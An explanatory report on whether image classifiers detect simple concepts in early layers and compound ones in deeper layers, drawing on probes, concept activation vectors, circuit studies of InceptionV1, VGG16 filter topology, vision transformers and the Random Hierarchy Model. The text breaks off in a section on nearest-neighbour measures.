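# Whether image classifiers represent simple concepts in early layers and compound concepts in deeper ones

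## Concepts, layers and probes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last outputs a score for every label. According to a common account, early layers detect simple concepts and deeper layers combine them into compound ones. Given a handwritten digit, the early layers would detect strokes and edges, later layers would combine the strokes into loops and intersections, and the last layers would combine those into a 9 or a 4.

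In this report, a concept is a property of an image that a person can name and label, such as "contains a loop" or "contains a horizontal stroke". Depth is a layer's position in the network, counted from the input, not the order in which layers settle during training. Finding the depth at which a network represents a concept requires a method for detecting that concept in a layer's activations. Much of the disagreement over whether simple concepts appear in earlier layers than compound ones is about which method to use.

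### One digit, layer by layer

Researchers have tested classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, since the 1990s. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, with no writer in both sets. Each image belongs to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. The original black-and-white scans were scaled to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, which introduced grey levels at the edges of the strokes. Each digit was then placed in a frame of 28 by 28 pixels with the ink's centre of mass at the middle, so the loops of different people's 9s fall in roughly the same part of the frame. The labels give only the digit. To study loops, researchers have to add loop labels themselves, either by inspecting each image or by assuming that every 9 has a loop, which is false when the writer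 leaves the top open.

To the network the 9 is a grid of 784 numbers, from 0 for blank paper to 255 for full ink (rescale them to run from 0 to 1). A convolutional network, the kind that most work on this question uses, begins by passing small grids of weights called filters over the image. Suppose a filter is 3 by 3 and each of its rows reads −1, 2, −1. At every position the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total by zero. Over a vertical pen line one pixel wide the total is 6. Over a horizontal line it is 0, and over solid ink it is also 0, because the weights cancel. (MNIST strokes are usually thicker than one pixel, in which case this filter fires along the two sides of the stroke. Filters that come out of training are seldom so tidy.)

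The totals from all positions form a new picture, the activation map, which here is 26 by 26. For the 9, the map is bright along the tail and the left and right sides of the loop, and dark at the loop's top and bottom. The same filter rotated 90 degrees gives roughly the reverse. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, so eight filters give eight maps. The numbers in these maps are the layer's activations for this image, and each number belongs to one unit.

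The network then pools each map by dividing it into 2 by 2 blocks and keeping only the largest value in each, which leaves eight maps of 13 by 13. A stroke that shifts by a pixel will often leave the pooled value unchanged, so the maps become somewhat less sensitive to small shifts but also somewhat less precise about position.

In a second convolutional layer, each filter runs over all eight pooled maps at once. A filter could have positive weights for the horizontal-stroke map in its top and bottom rows, and for the vertical-stroke map in its left and right columns. It would then respond to a small closed ring by combining strokes, as the common account describes. Training need not produce such a filter, because it only adjusts the weights so that the network labels more digits correctly.

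The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, which treat the activations as one long list instead of a grid. Each unit has a separate weight for every number in the list. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the network turns their values into ten probabilities.

A unit's receptive field is the patch of the input image that can affect that unit. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) treats the receptive field as the key quantity for linking a feature inside a network to a region of the image. Receptive fields grow with depth, in this example from 3 by 3 pixels in the first layer to 8 by 8 in the second, about the size of a small loop. A unit in the fully connected layers can draw on the whole image. These sizes are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that the effective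 receptive field, the part that has a real influence on the unit, fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

### Reading a concept out of a layer

The usual instrument for finding a concept in a layer is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$, leave the network itself untouched, and train a separate classifier on them:

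$$f_k(h_k) = \operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ a list of offsets, and softmax the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities adding up to one. Alain and Bengio predicted the network's own output classes this way, and pointed out that any other set of labels would serve. For a single yes-or-no concept the formula reduces to

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_k(x) + b)}}$$

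where $w$ is one list of weights, as long as the list of activations, and $b$ is now a single number. A researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on images with and without a loop, then tests the probe on images that it has not met. If it predicts well there, the concept is decodable from layer $k$. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a low score usually means that no flat boundary in that layer does the job.

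The probe's weights also define a direction. The probe's decision boundary, where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, is a flat surface (a hyperplane) in the space of activations. If $h$ and $h'$ both lie on it, subtracting one equation from the other gives $w \cdot (h - h') = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to the surface. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) call this perpendicular vector the concept activation vector, or CAV. To find it, they collect images that show the concept (photographs of striped things, say) and a set of random images, flatten the layer's maps for each image into one list, train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, and keep the vector perpendicular to its boundary. With eight pooled maps of 13 by 13, the CAV for "contains a loop" would be a list of 1,352 numbers.

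Kim and colleagues wanted the vector in order to ask a further question, whether the concept matters to the network's answer. Write $g_9$ for the function by which the rest of the network turns layer $k$'s activations into the score for "9", and $v$ for the CAV scaled to length one. The sensitivity of that score to the concept, for image $x$, is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla g_9(h_k(x)) \cdot v$$

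which is positive when a small push of the activations along $v$ raises the score. Their summary figure for a class is the share of its images with a positive $S$. A probe score and a sensitivity can come apart. A layer may permit an excellent loop probe while the score for "9" barely moves along the probe's direction.

### Where the simple-to-compound order comes from

The idea is older than convolutional networks and came from research on cats. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of forty anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which light could influence its firing. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple. A typical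 simple cell's receptive field had a narrow strip where light excited the cell, with a strip on either side where light suppressed it. The cell fired when a slit of light was at the right angle. Turning the slit more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to weaken or abolish the response, and diffuse light had almost no effect. The −1, 2, −1 filter above is a crude version of this arrangement of strips.

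Hubel and Wiesel called the other 70 cells complex. Many of these also responded best to a line or edge at one angle, but its position within the receptive field mattered little. To explain both types, they proposed that each simple cell receives input from cells in the relay station between eye and cortex whose small round fields lie along a line. Each complex cell would in turn receive input from several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly staggered positions.

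People who cite this work for the common account tend to overlook two points. First, the step from a simple to a complex cell adds tolerance to position but no new parts. Hubel and Wiesel remark that the supposedly higher cells are in a sense less selective than the cells that feed them, and their "complex" cell corresponds to pooling much better than to a loop detector. The paper mentions cells that respond to whole forms only as speculation about what might lie further up. Second, the wiring was a conjecture. Hubel and Wiesel stated that they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input, and called their diagrams "obviously tentative".

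Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, extended the scheme to higher layers and simulated it on a computer. The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features through trainable connections, and all the S-cells in one "plane" share the same connections at different positions, like a filter in a modern network. A C-cell fires if any S-cell in a group of neighbours on one plane fires, which makes it tolerant to small shifts. The network has three such pairs of layers, and receptive fields widen until each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole input.

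Fukushima uses the letter A to illustrate how the network works. One plane of first-stage cells responds to the peak at the top, and others respond to the two places where the crossbar meets a leg. A second-stage S-cell receives all three signals and fires only when the features' relative positions are close enough to the right arrangement. It does not fire if features that do not belong, such as loose line ends, appear in its receptive field. Later stages repeat the operation over wider areas, until one cell responds to "A" wherever it appears.

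This is almost word for word the common account of image classifiers, but Fukushima offers the A as a rough sketch and warns that the network will not always form exactly those feature detectors. He concedes that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since physiologists had found complex cells with direct input from the relay station, but he keeps it as a picture of the main stream of information. He proposed the network as a working hypothesis about how the brain recognises patterns, with character reading as an engineering benefit. He trained it on idealised digits and letters on a 16 by 16 grid, first 0 to 4, then X, Y, T and Z, then all ten digits. It worked on all ten only with careful tuning, and a version for handwritten digits came later. *Neocognitron*, Fukushima's (2007) article for the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, states the order as a general rule,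 with edges and lines in the lower stages and parts of the learned patterns in the higher ones.

Convolutional networks kept the neocognitron's alternation of shared filters and pooling but changed how the filters are learned. The neocognitron strengthened whichever cells responded most, without using labels, while a modern classifier adjusts all its weights together to reduce its errors on labelled images. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described a commercial convolutional system that read several million cheques a day. Fukushima's description of what the layers contain carried over with the architecture, although the layers were now trained differently.

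### Decodable, dedicated, built

"The second layer represents loops" can mean at least three things. It can mean that loops are decodable there, so a probe can predict them from the layer's activations. It can mean that the layer has a unit or direction whose value rises when a loop is present and responds to little else. Or it can mean that the network builds the loop, computing it from simpler concepts, such as strokes and curves, that earlier layers have picked out. Writers move from one meaning to the next without saying so, but the loop of a 9 shows that one doesn't establish the next.

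A probe can decode a loop even if no part of the network is dedicated to loops. The pixels already contain all the information about the loop that any later layer can have. Alain and Bengio explain this with the data processing inequality: if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Layers can only make the information easier or harder for a linear classifier to use, and on MNIST much of it is easy to use from the start. A linear classifier on raw pixels misclassifies only 12.0 per cent of the test digits, according to LeCun and colleagues' error table.

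Suppose a probe on the first pooled layer is trained to tell 9s from 7s and open-topped 4s, under the label "contains a loop". Because the digits are centred, the curve that closes the 9 tends to fall in the same part of the frame. The probe can do well by giving a little weight to each of many units that respond to strokes there, all of which also fire for strokes in a 2 or a 5. Fitting a probe produces a direction even if the network has none dedicated to loops. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV, so they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard vectors whose results are inconsistent. Showing that a direction is dedicated to loops requires further evidence, for instance that it also tracks loops in 6s and 8s, or that ablation (removing it from the activations) damages what later layers do with loops.

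A network can have a unit that detects loops without building them from strokes. Suppose the first layer has filters of 11 by 11 pixels instead of 3 by 3, and one filter has positive weights in a ring and negative weights inside and outside it. That unit matches a template directly against the pixels, so it fires on the loop of a 9 and on hardly anything else, with no input from stroke detectors. The same layer might also contain stroke detectors. In another network, stroke detectors might sit in an earlier layer than the loop unit, while the loop unit gets its input mainly through units no person could name. A researcher who found strokes early and a loop unit late might wrongly conclude that the network builds the loop from the strokes.

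Conversely, a network could build a concept from simpler ones without having a single unit for it. For example, it could compute loops from strokes and spread the result over fifty units, each of which also helps detect something else.

According to Hubel and Wiesel, one could settle whether a cell's response is built from simpler ones by finding what the cell responds to and then examining, one by one, the receptive fields of all the cells that feed it. They judged the methods of 1962 hopelessly inadequate for doing this in the cortex. In an artificial network we can inspect every weight, but it is hard to determine what the feeding units represent. Fukushima's example of the letter A suggests an easier test, which is to rearrange the parts without changing them and see whether the response disappears.

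Different answers to these questions lead to three views of the common account. The compositional view holds that deeper layers build compound features from simpler ones, such as loops from strokes. The class-separation view holds that concept scores rise with depth because training separates the digit classes, which also makes any concept correlated with class easier to decode. The third view holds that a concept's compositional complexity, the number of simpler parts and relations needed to define it, does not determine the layer at which it becomes decodable.

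## The view that deeper layers build compound features from simpler ones

According to the compositional view, units in a network's first layer respond to edges at particular angles and places. Units in the second layer respond to particular arrangements of edges, largely regardless of small shifts in the edges. Units in deeper layers respond to larger arrangements that match parts of familiar objects, and those in still deeper layers respond to whole objects as arrangements of parts. The network learns these features from labelled images, without anyone designing them. Kim and colleagues credit the idea to earlier findings, including Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on visualising convolutional networks. They describe deeper layers as using combinations of lower-level features to infer higher-level ones.

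The best evidence that deeper layers build compound features from simpler ones comes from researchers who have traced the weights connecting one layer's units to the next. Finding strokes in early layers and loops in later ones would not show that the network builds the loops from the strokes.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the most ambitious version of this view, in three claims that it calls deliberately speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activations and often single units. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study to understand what they compute. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The second claim matters most here because, if it is true, the weights show how a network builds compound features from simpler ones.

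### From edges to circles in InceptionV1

Most of the examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Its first five layers have 1,056 units, counting each filter and its whole activation map as one unit. The table lists the main kinds of unit in each layer. People grouped the units by hand, and some of the groupings are only a convenience.

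| Layer | Main kinds of unit | What feeds them |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edge filters, colour-contrast filters | Pixels |
| conv2d1 | Edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and a swap of light and dark | Several edge filters at similar angles |
| conv2d2 | Line detectors (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners, one very small circle | Short pieces of edge |
| mixed3a | Early curve detectors, small circles, triangles, detectors for the absence of colour | Lines, tiny curves, colour detectors |
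| mixed3b | Full curve detectors, circles, spirals, S-shapes, object boundaries, crude heads | Early curves, lines, texture differences |

An edge filter in conv2d0 might fire for dark on the left and light on the right. The layer usually has a second filter with the same weights but opposite signs, which fires for light on the left and dark on the right. A conv2d1 unit with positive weights on both fires whichever side is darker. It also tolerates small shifts, because the second filter fires at offsets where the first does not. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells had much the same tolerance, and in both cases combining the simpler units adds no new part to the pattern detected.

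Detectors for new shapes first appear in conv2d2, whose filters cover 3 by 3 positions. A line detector there has positive weights for the same edge angle at several positions in a row. A tiny curve detector has positive weights for an edge angle that turns slightly from one position to the next, so it fires when short pieces of edge lie along an arc.

The same operation repeats on a larger scale between mixed3a and mixed3b. The full curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers one orientation. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 by 5 grid of weights that links an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation. The positive weights themselves lie in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore fires when small arcs line up along the path of a larger arc. Early detectors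 of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the response. (To get a single grid, they multiplied out two successive layers of weights, which ignores one step where the network sets negative values to zero.)

A small circle detector in mixed3a combines curves into a closed shape. Its main inputs are the tiny curve detectors and the one tiny circle detector in conv2d2. In a simplified example with invented weights, a circle unit receives input from only four curve detectors, for arcs that bulge left, right, up and down. At the left of its window, it has a weight of +1 for the left-bulging arc and −1 for the right-bulging one, and the other three sides follow the same rule. Real weights are messier. A ring has every arc in the right place, so the total is 4. If the left and right arcs swap places, so that they bulge inwards,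 the total is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the unit does not activate even though the image contains the same four arcs.

This is the rearrangement test that Fukushima's letter A suggested. However, a ring-shaped template applied directly to the pixels might also stop responding, so the response alone can't show whether the network builds the circle from arcs. We can tell from the weights, which show that the unit's input comes from curve detectors and where in the window each one contributes.

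Spirals and S-shapes in mixed3b are built the same way, with the curves in different positions. Some circuits combine features by logic rather than by spatial arrangement. For example, the mixed3a units that detect black-and-white regions have almost only negative weights, which connect them to colour detectors, so they fire when none of the colours is present.

All of this depends on the curve units really being curve units, which Olah and colleagues support with seven arguments. Four of them concern what makes the units fire, and so whether the units are dedicated to curves:

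- An image optimised from scratch to excite a unit turns into curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves excite it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- When the researchers rotate an image that excites one unit, its response fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over.

The other three concern the connections between units. The incoming weights implement a sensible procedure for detecting curves, the outgoing weights connect to units that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and a person can write the weights by hand.

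The handmade version is the most persuasive of the seven because it tests whether the explanation is complete enough to work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built an artificial network from the principles they had found in the weights, then showed it and the trained network the same synthetic curves. The handmade units responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade network has around 50,000 parameters. It lacks the trained units' robustness to colour and texture, which suggests that the explanation covers how the trained curve units respond to shape but not everything they do.

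The evidence is thinner for larger concepts. Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head circuit that spans four layers. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit combines the two and fires for either. This is striking because the network could have tolerated both directions more simply, with units that ignored the layout of eyes, snout and fur. But in 2020 the researchers had not yet tested their account by editing the circuit's weights and checking that the units changed as predicted. They also note that parts of a head can reach the later detectors more directly, without going through the left and right pathways.

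The car example from Olah and colleagues both supports and complicates the view. In mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, one unit fires for windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom, as the compositional view predicts. The next layer has no dedicated car unit. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, an arrangement they call superposition. They suggest that superposition saves units, and that later layers can still separate cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

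Superposition also limits this method. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no property that all three share. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Later work has eased the problem somewhat. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a longer list. In mixed3a and mixed3b, that list was eight times as long as the list of units. The method split some units with several meanings into simpler features. It also found curve detectors that no single unit had revealed, which filled gaps in the known family. Curves seem to be better represented than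 the unit-by-unit study had suggested.

The order in the table is not strictly from simple to compound. The first circle detector, a very small one, appears in conv2d2 alongside the first lines and curves, and the mixed3a circle detectors build on it. The progression with depth in InceptionV1 is therefore partly in the size of the shapes rather than their complexity. The published circuits are also only the ones that somebody managed to understand, so they may not be representative. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors in three other well-known convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they describe their evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal.

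### Filter shapes in VGG16

A method that doesn't require anyone to interpret units one at a time is less open to selection. In *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018) treated each 3 by 3 grid of weights as a point in nine-dimensional space and studied the shape of the cloud formed by each layer's points. They kept only the dense parts of the cloud, because a few odd filters can completely change its apparent shape. They then used Mapper, which groups nearby points and links overlapping groups, to represent the cloud as a graph. As a check, they computed persistent homology, which counts the loops that remain across coarser and finer scales.

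Edge filters form a loop in this space. Give the positions in the grid coordinates $x$ and $y$ running over −1, 0 and 1, and consider the weights

$$f_\theta(x, y) = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$$

At $\theta = 0$ every row is −1, 0, 1, so the filter detects a vertical edge. As $\theta$ increases, the edge rotates, and after 360 degrees the filter returns to its original form. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson call this loop the primary circle, and earlier work had found it among the most common small patches of natural photographs. Two secondary circles pass through filters that detect lines. One of them contains the −1, 2, −1 stroke detector from the example above.

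Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson applied the method to VGG16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, pretrained on ImageNet. In the first two layers, they found only a primary circle. Patches from the secondary circles appeared in layer 4. Higher layers contained line crossings and bullseyes, whose centre and surround have opposite signs. They conclude that higher layers encode higher levels of abstraction, as in the mammalian visual pathway.

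The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A filter in layer 10 takes the activation maps of layer 9 as input, not the pixels. A bullseye pattern in its weights means that the unit responds when some layer-9 feature is present at one position and absent around it. The photograph need not contain a bullseye, and the layer-9 feature may have no name. Each unit also sums the outputs of hundreds of these 3 by 3 grids, one for each map in the layer below, while the analysis treats the grids separately. The VGG16 result does show that deeper layers combine their inputs in more intricate spatial patterns than early layers do. Building compound features would require something like that, since a network that only pooled and averaged its early features would not need weight patterns shaped like line crossings.

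Their smaller networks fit the pattern less well. On MNIST, they trained a network with two convolutional layers 100 times, for 40,000 steps each time. The primary circle was clear in the first layer. It was more diffuse in the second, where persistent homology did not confirm a loop and they report no bullseyes or crossings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the second layer of a greyscale version did contain a bullseye. But in a version with separate colour channels, the first layer already had the line filters that VGG16 had only in layer 4. The depth at which a pattern appears depends on the network and the data.

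Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson also followed the greyscale CIFAR-10 network as it trained. Its first layer formed an edge circle after about 200 steps, but the circle began to break up around step 900, giving way to patches more like lines. The second layer showed an edge circle only after 1,000 or 2,000 steps. They suggest that the second layer may have been compensating for the change in the first.

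### Colours and objects, layer by layer

The compositional view also implies that compound concepts should become decodable by probes in deeper layers than simple ones. Kim and colleagues could check this with little extra work, because each concept activation vector comes from a linear classifier whose accuracy they could measure.

They worked with two networks, GoogleNet (also called InceptionV1) and the later Inception V3. Their concepts included colours, textures, objects and people, none of which were categories the networks had learned to output. The example images came from existing collections and a search engine, with as few as 30 for some concepts. They measured the accuracy of each concept's classifier at each layer on a held-out set one third the size of the training set.

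Accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose in higher layers, while accuracy for colours was high in every layer. Kim and colleagues took this as confirmation that lower layers detect simple features and higher layers combine them.

The view predicts the rise for objects. The flat line for colours means that these simple concepts stayed decodable at every layer tested, instead of appearing early and then giving way to others. But colour is a special case among simple concepts because it is already present in the pixels, so a network needs no layers to compute it. Colours are also not necessary parts of objects in the way that curves are necessary parts of loops, since a network could recognise a chair without using its colour. Edges, curves and circles would have made a better test, as would including the lowest layers of the network. The lowest layer in Kim and colleagues' layer-by-layer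 sensitivity results for GoogleNet is mixed3a, which already contains curve detectors.

They present the accuracies only as rough lower bounds for where a network learns each concept. Their sensitivity scores, which measure whether a concept affects the network's answer, add a little support for the view. Stripes, a texture, influenced the score for "zebra" in fairly early layers, while the link between "ping-pong ball" and images of people of a particular race grew stronger close to the output.

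### Vision transformers

The order from small, simple features to large, complex ones may follow from the architecture alone, which would explain much of the evidence so far. In a convolutional network, early units see only a small patch of the image, so they could not detect a chair even if training pushed them to. Vision transformers allow a test of this explanation. They cut the image into patches and, in every block of layers, let each patch draw information from every other patch, so even the first block can combine information from the whole image.

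*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) compares four vision transformers that have the same architecture, with 12 blocks and 768 output units per block, but were trained differently. One learned to classify labelled ImageNet images, CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels. The paper also includes ResNet50, a convolutional network, for comparison.

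Dorszewski and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, rather than trained probes, to give each unit a one-word label. The tool records which of 113,305 test images activate the unit most, then uses CLIP's ability to match pictures and words to find the best description among 20,000 common English words. They kept only units whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, which left around 310 to 330 of the 768 units in each layer. The remaining labels included 1,450 different words, which they sorted into categories such as colours, textures and materials, and objects and machines, with help from two chatbots and some manual correction.

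In all four transformers, colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks. Objects, animals and plants were uncommon at first but dominated by the end. The number of different labels roughly doubled from fewer than 100 in early blocks, where units often share a label. For example, 19 units in the first block of the transformer trained on labels had the label "green". ResNet50 followed the same general sequence, with somewhat more texture units in its middle layers.

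They also took the five images that activated each unit most and scored their visual complexity with a model trained on human ratings. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in three of the transformers, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle blocks, fell a little and rose again in the last. The number of different labels in DINOv2 was also unusual, declining slightly over the early blocks and jumping sharply at the end, and its units for places and activities were most common in the middle blocks. Even so, DINOv2 started with colours and ended with objects and living things.

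The result rules out the simplest version of the explanation that small receptive fields force the order from simple to complex, since these networks didn't have them. Three of the four also never used class labels in their main training, so the order doesn't depend on learning to separate named classes. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several nonlinear steps, whatever the architecture.

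The study has two limits as evidence about loops and strokes. Its categories include no lines, curves or other shapes, so it traces a path from colours through textures to objects and does not address whether parts of shapes come before whole shapes. It also gives each unit one label and drops most units, so it records what some units are dedicated to, not what a probe could decode from the whole layer. That difference probably explains an apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues. The study finds almost no colour units in the last block of a transformer, whereas Kim and colleagues could decode colours at every layer of convolutional networks. A layer can have almost no units that respond mainly to green and still carry enough information, spread over many units, for a probe to pick out green images.

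The mix of concepts also changes with the task. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the transformers further on images of blood cells, where colour and texture matter more than everyday objects, the share of colour and texture units rose and the share of object units fell.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

None of these studies explains why training should produce a hierarchy. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) investigated that question in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, using an artificial task whose hierarchy they had designed.

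In the Random Hierarchy Model, the inputs are strings of symbols, not pictures. Each class has $m$ spellings, each a group of $s$ high-level symbols. Each high-level symbol in turn has $m$ spellings in symbols of the next level down, and so on through $L$ levels. The spelling rules are chosen at random and then fixed, and no group of symbols spells more than one thing. A network receives only the lowest-level string, which has $d = s^L$ symbols, and must name the class. The structure resembles that of a face, which consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, each of which can be drawn with edges in several ways.

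In an example with two classes, $s = 2$, $L = 3$ and $m = 3$, each string is eight symbols long. Generating a string requires one choice of spelling for the class, two for the symbols below it and four for the symbols below those. These seven choices have three options each, so each class has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible strings.

Groups that spell the same higher symbol are synonyms. An efficient way to solve the task is to replace each group of bottom symbols with the symbol that it spells, which makes the string $s$ times shorter, and to repeat the step until only the class is left. To find out whether networks do something similar, Cagnetta and colleagues measured how much a layer's activations change when one swaps synonyms:

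$$S_{k,l} = \frac{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(P_l x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f_k(x) - f_k(y) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ stands for the activations of layer $k$ on input $x$, $P_l$ replaces every level-$l$ group in the input with a randomly chosen synonym, $y$ is an unrelated input, and the angle brackets denote averages. A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's activations as much as switching to an unrelated input would, and a value near 0 means that swapping barely changes them.

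They trained convolutional networks with $L + 1$ layers. Given enough examples, the networks became insensitive to level-1 synonyms from layer 2 onwards, and in general to level-$l$ synonyms from layer $l + 1$ onwards. The first layer can't become insensitive to synonyms because a single linear step generally can't give the same output for different spellings. Deeper layers were thus insensitive to synonyms at higher levels of the hierarchy, as the compositional view predicts. However, this insensitivity appeared at the same training set size for every level, so higher levels did not require more data.

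The match implies that low-level detail should become less decodable with depth. If layer 3 no longer encodes which bottom symbols spelled a given higher symbol, a probe on layer 3 should have trouble recovering them. But in work on real images, Kim and colleagues found colours decodable throughout the network. Colour may survive because, unlike the choice between interchangeable spellings, it helps to distinguish some ImageNet classes, as red does for fire engines. Real networks may also discard much less than perfect invariance would require.

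The main result concerns the number of training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a network as having learned the task when its test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. For deep networks, the number of examples needed was about

$$P^* \simeq n_c\, m^L$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes. Since $d = s^L$, this number grows only as a power of the input length. Networks with two layers needed a number proportional to all the strings that exist, which grows exponentially with length. With eight classes, $m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$, the formula gives 4,096 examples, out of $8^8$ or about 16.8 million possible strings. Depth alone was not enough. Deep networks set up so that their internal features barely change during training also needed exponentially many examples.

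The formula follows from a counting argument. Because the spelling rules are random, each group of bottom symbols appears slightly more often in some classes than in others, and this pattern is the same for synonyms. A network can use this shared pattern to identify synonyms. With $v$ symbols in each level's vocabulary, the relative size of this signal is about $(m^L/(mv))^{-1/2}$. With $P$ training examples, the random error in estimating it is about $(P/(n_c m v))^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when $P = n_c m^L$, which is the number of examples at which the networks succeeded.

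For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues used 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 spellings to estimate that a deep network would need between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is in the range that modern networks need. This is encouraging but weak support, because nobody has counted the levels or spellings in photographs and the estimate depends heavily on both. The theory shows that deep networks can learn a hierarchy of parts from relatively few examples if the data have one, but it is an assumption that handwritten digits have a hierarchy of this kind.

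They also ran the task with the correlations removed, so that every group of symbols was equally common in every class, but kept the hierarchy of rules. Deep networks then did little better than guessing on new strings, even though their architecture still matched the hierarchy and they had trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings. In this model, at least, training leads a network to learn the parts only when the parts on their own are correlated with the class.

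## The view that concept scores rise with depth because classes separate

Kim and colleagues found that probes for objects score higher in deeper layers, and proponents of the compositional view take this as a sign that the network assembles objects from parts. The class-separation view explains the same rise without assuming this. Training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so each layer moves images with the same label a little closer together and images with different labels a little further apart. Any concept that tends to occur with certain labels then becomes easier to decode in deeper layers, whether it is compound or simple, and whether or not the network has a direction dedicated to it.

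This explanation requires that classes separate gradually through the layers, rather than all at once at the end, and that this separation carry over to concepts.

### Class probes, layer by layer

Alain and Bengio's class probes are relevant to the first condition. Training directly pushes only the last layer's activations to be linearly separable, because a linear classifier has to work on them. Alain and Bengio regard any linear separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

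Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and they placed a probe before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. After training, the probes' test error fell at every step except for a small rise at the first fully connected layer. But the error also fell with depth before training, from 8 per cent to 2 per cent, when the weights were random. The largest improvement came at the first step that replaces negative values with zero. On digits, a probe score can therefore rise with depth in a network that has learned nothing, so a claim about what training does needs an untrained network as its baseline.

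They also probed a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. To keep the probes small, they pooled each activation map to one number.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Numbers per image for the probe | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The probes' error rose only once, by one point between blocks 7 and 8. Some of the improvement between groups of blocks may come from the probes having more inputs, but the error also fell within every group, where the number of inputs stays the same. Probes on Inception v3, each fitted to 1,000 randomly chosen activations, improved almost as steadily. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising and left explaining it to later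 work.

Depth alone does not produce the improvement. In another experiment, they trained a fully connected network with 128 layers on MNIST, with a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network learned, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal.

### Nearest neighbours in LeNet-5

A probe has weights of its own to fit, so its score reflects the fitting as well as the layer. Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, used a measure with nothing to fit. For each image, find the other image whose activations at layer $k$ are closest, and check whether the two have the same label. The share of mismatches is

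$$E_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{\mathrm{nn}_k(i)} \neq y_i\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image $i$ and $\mathrm{nn}_k(i)$ is its nearest neighbour at layer $k$. A low $E_k$ means that images of the same digit lie close together.

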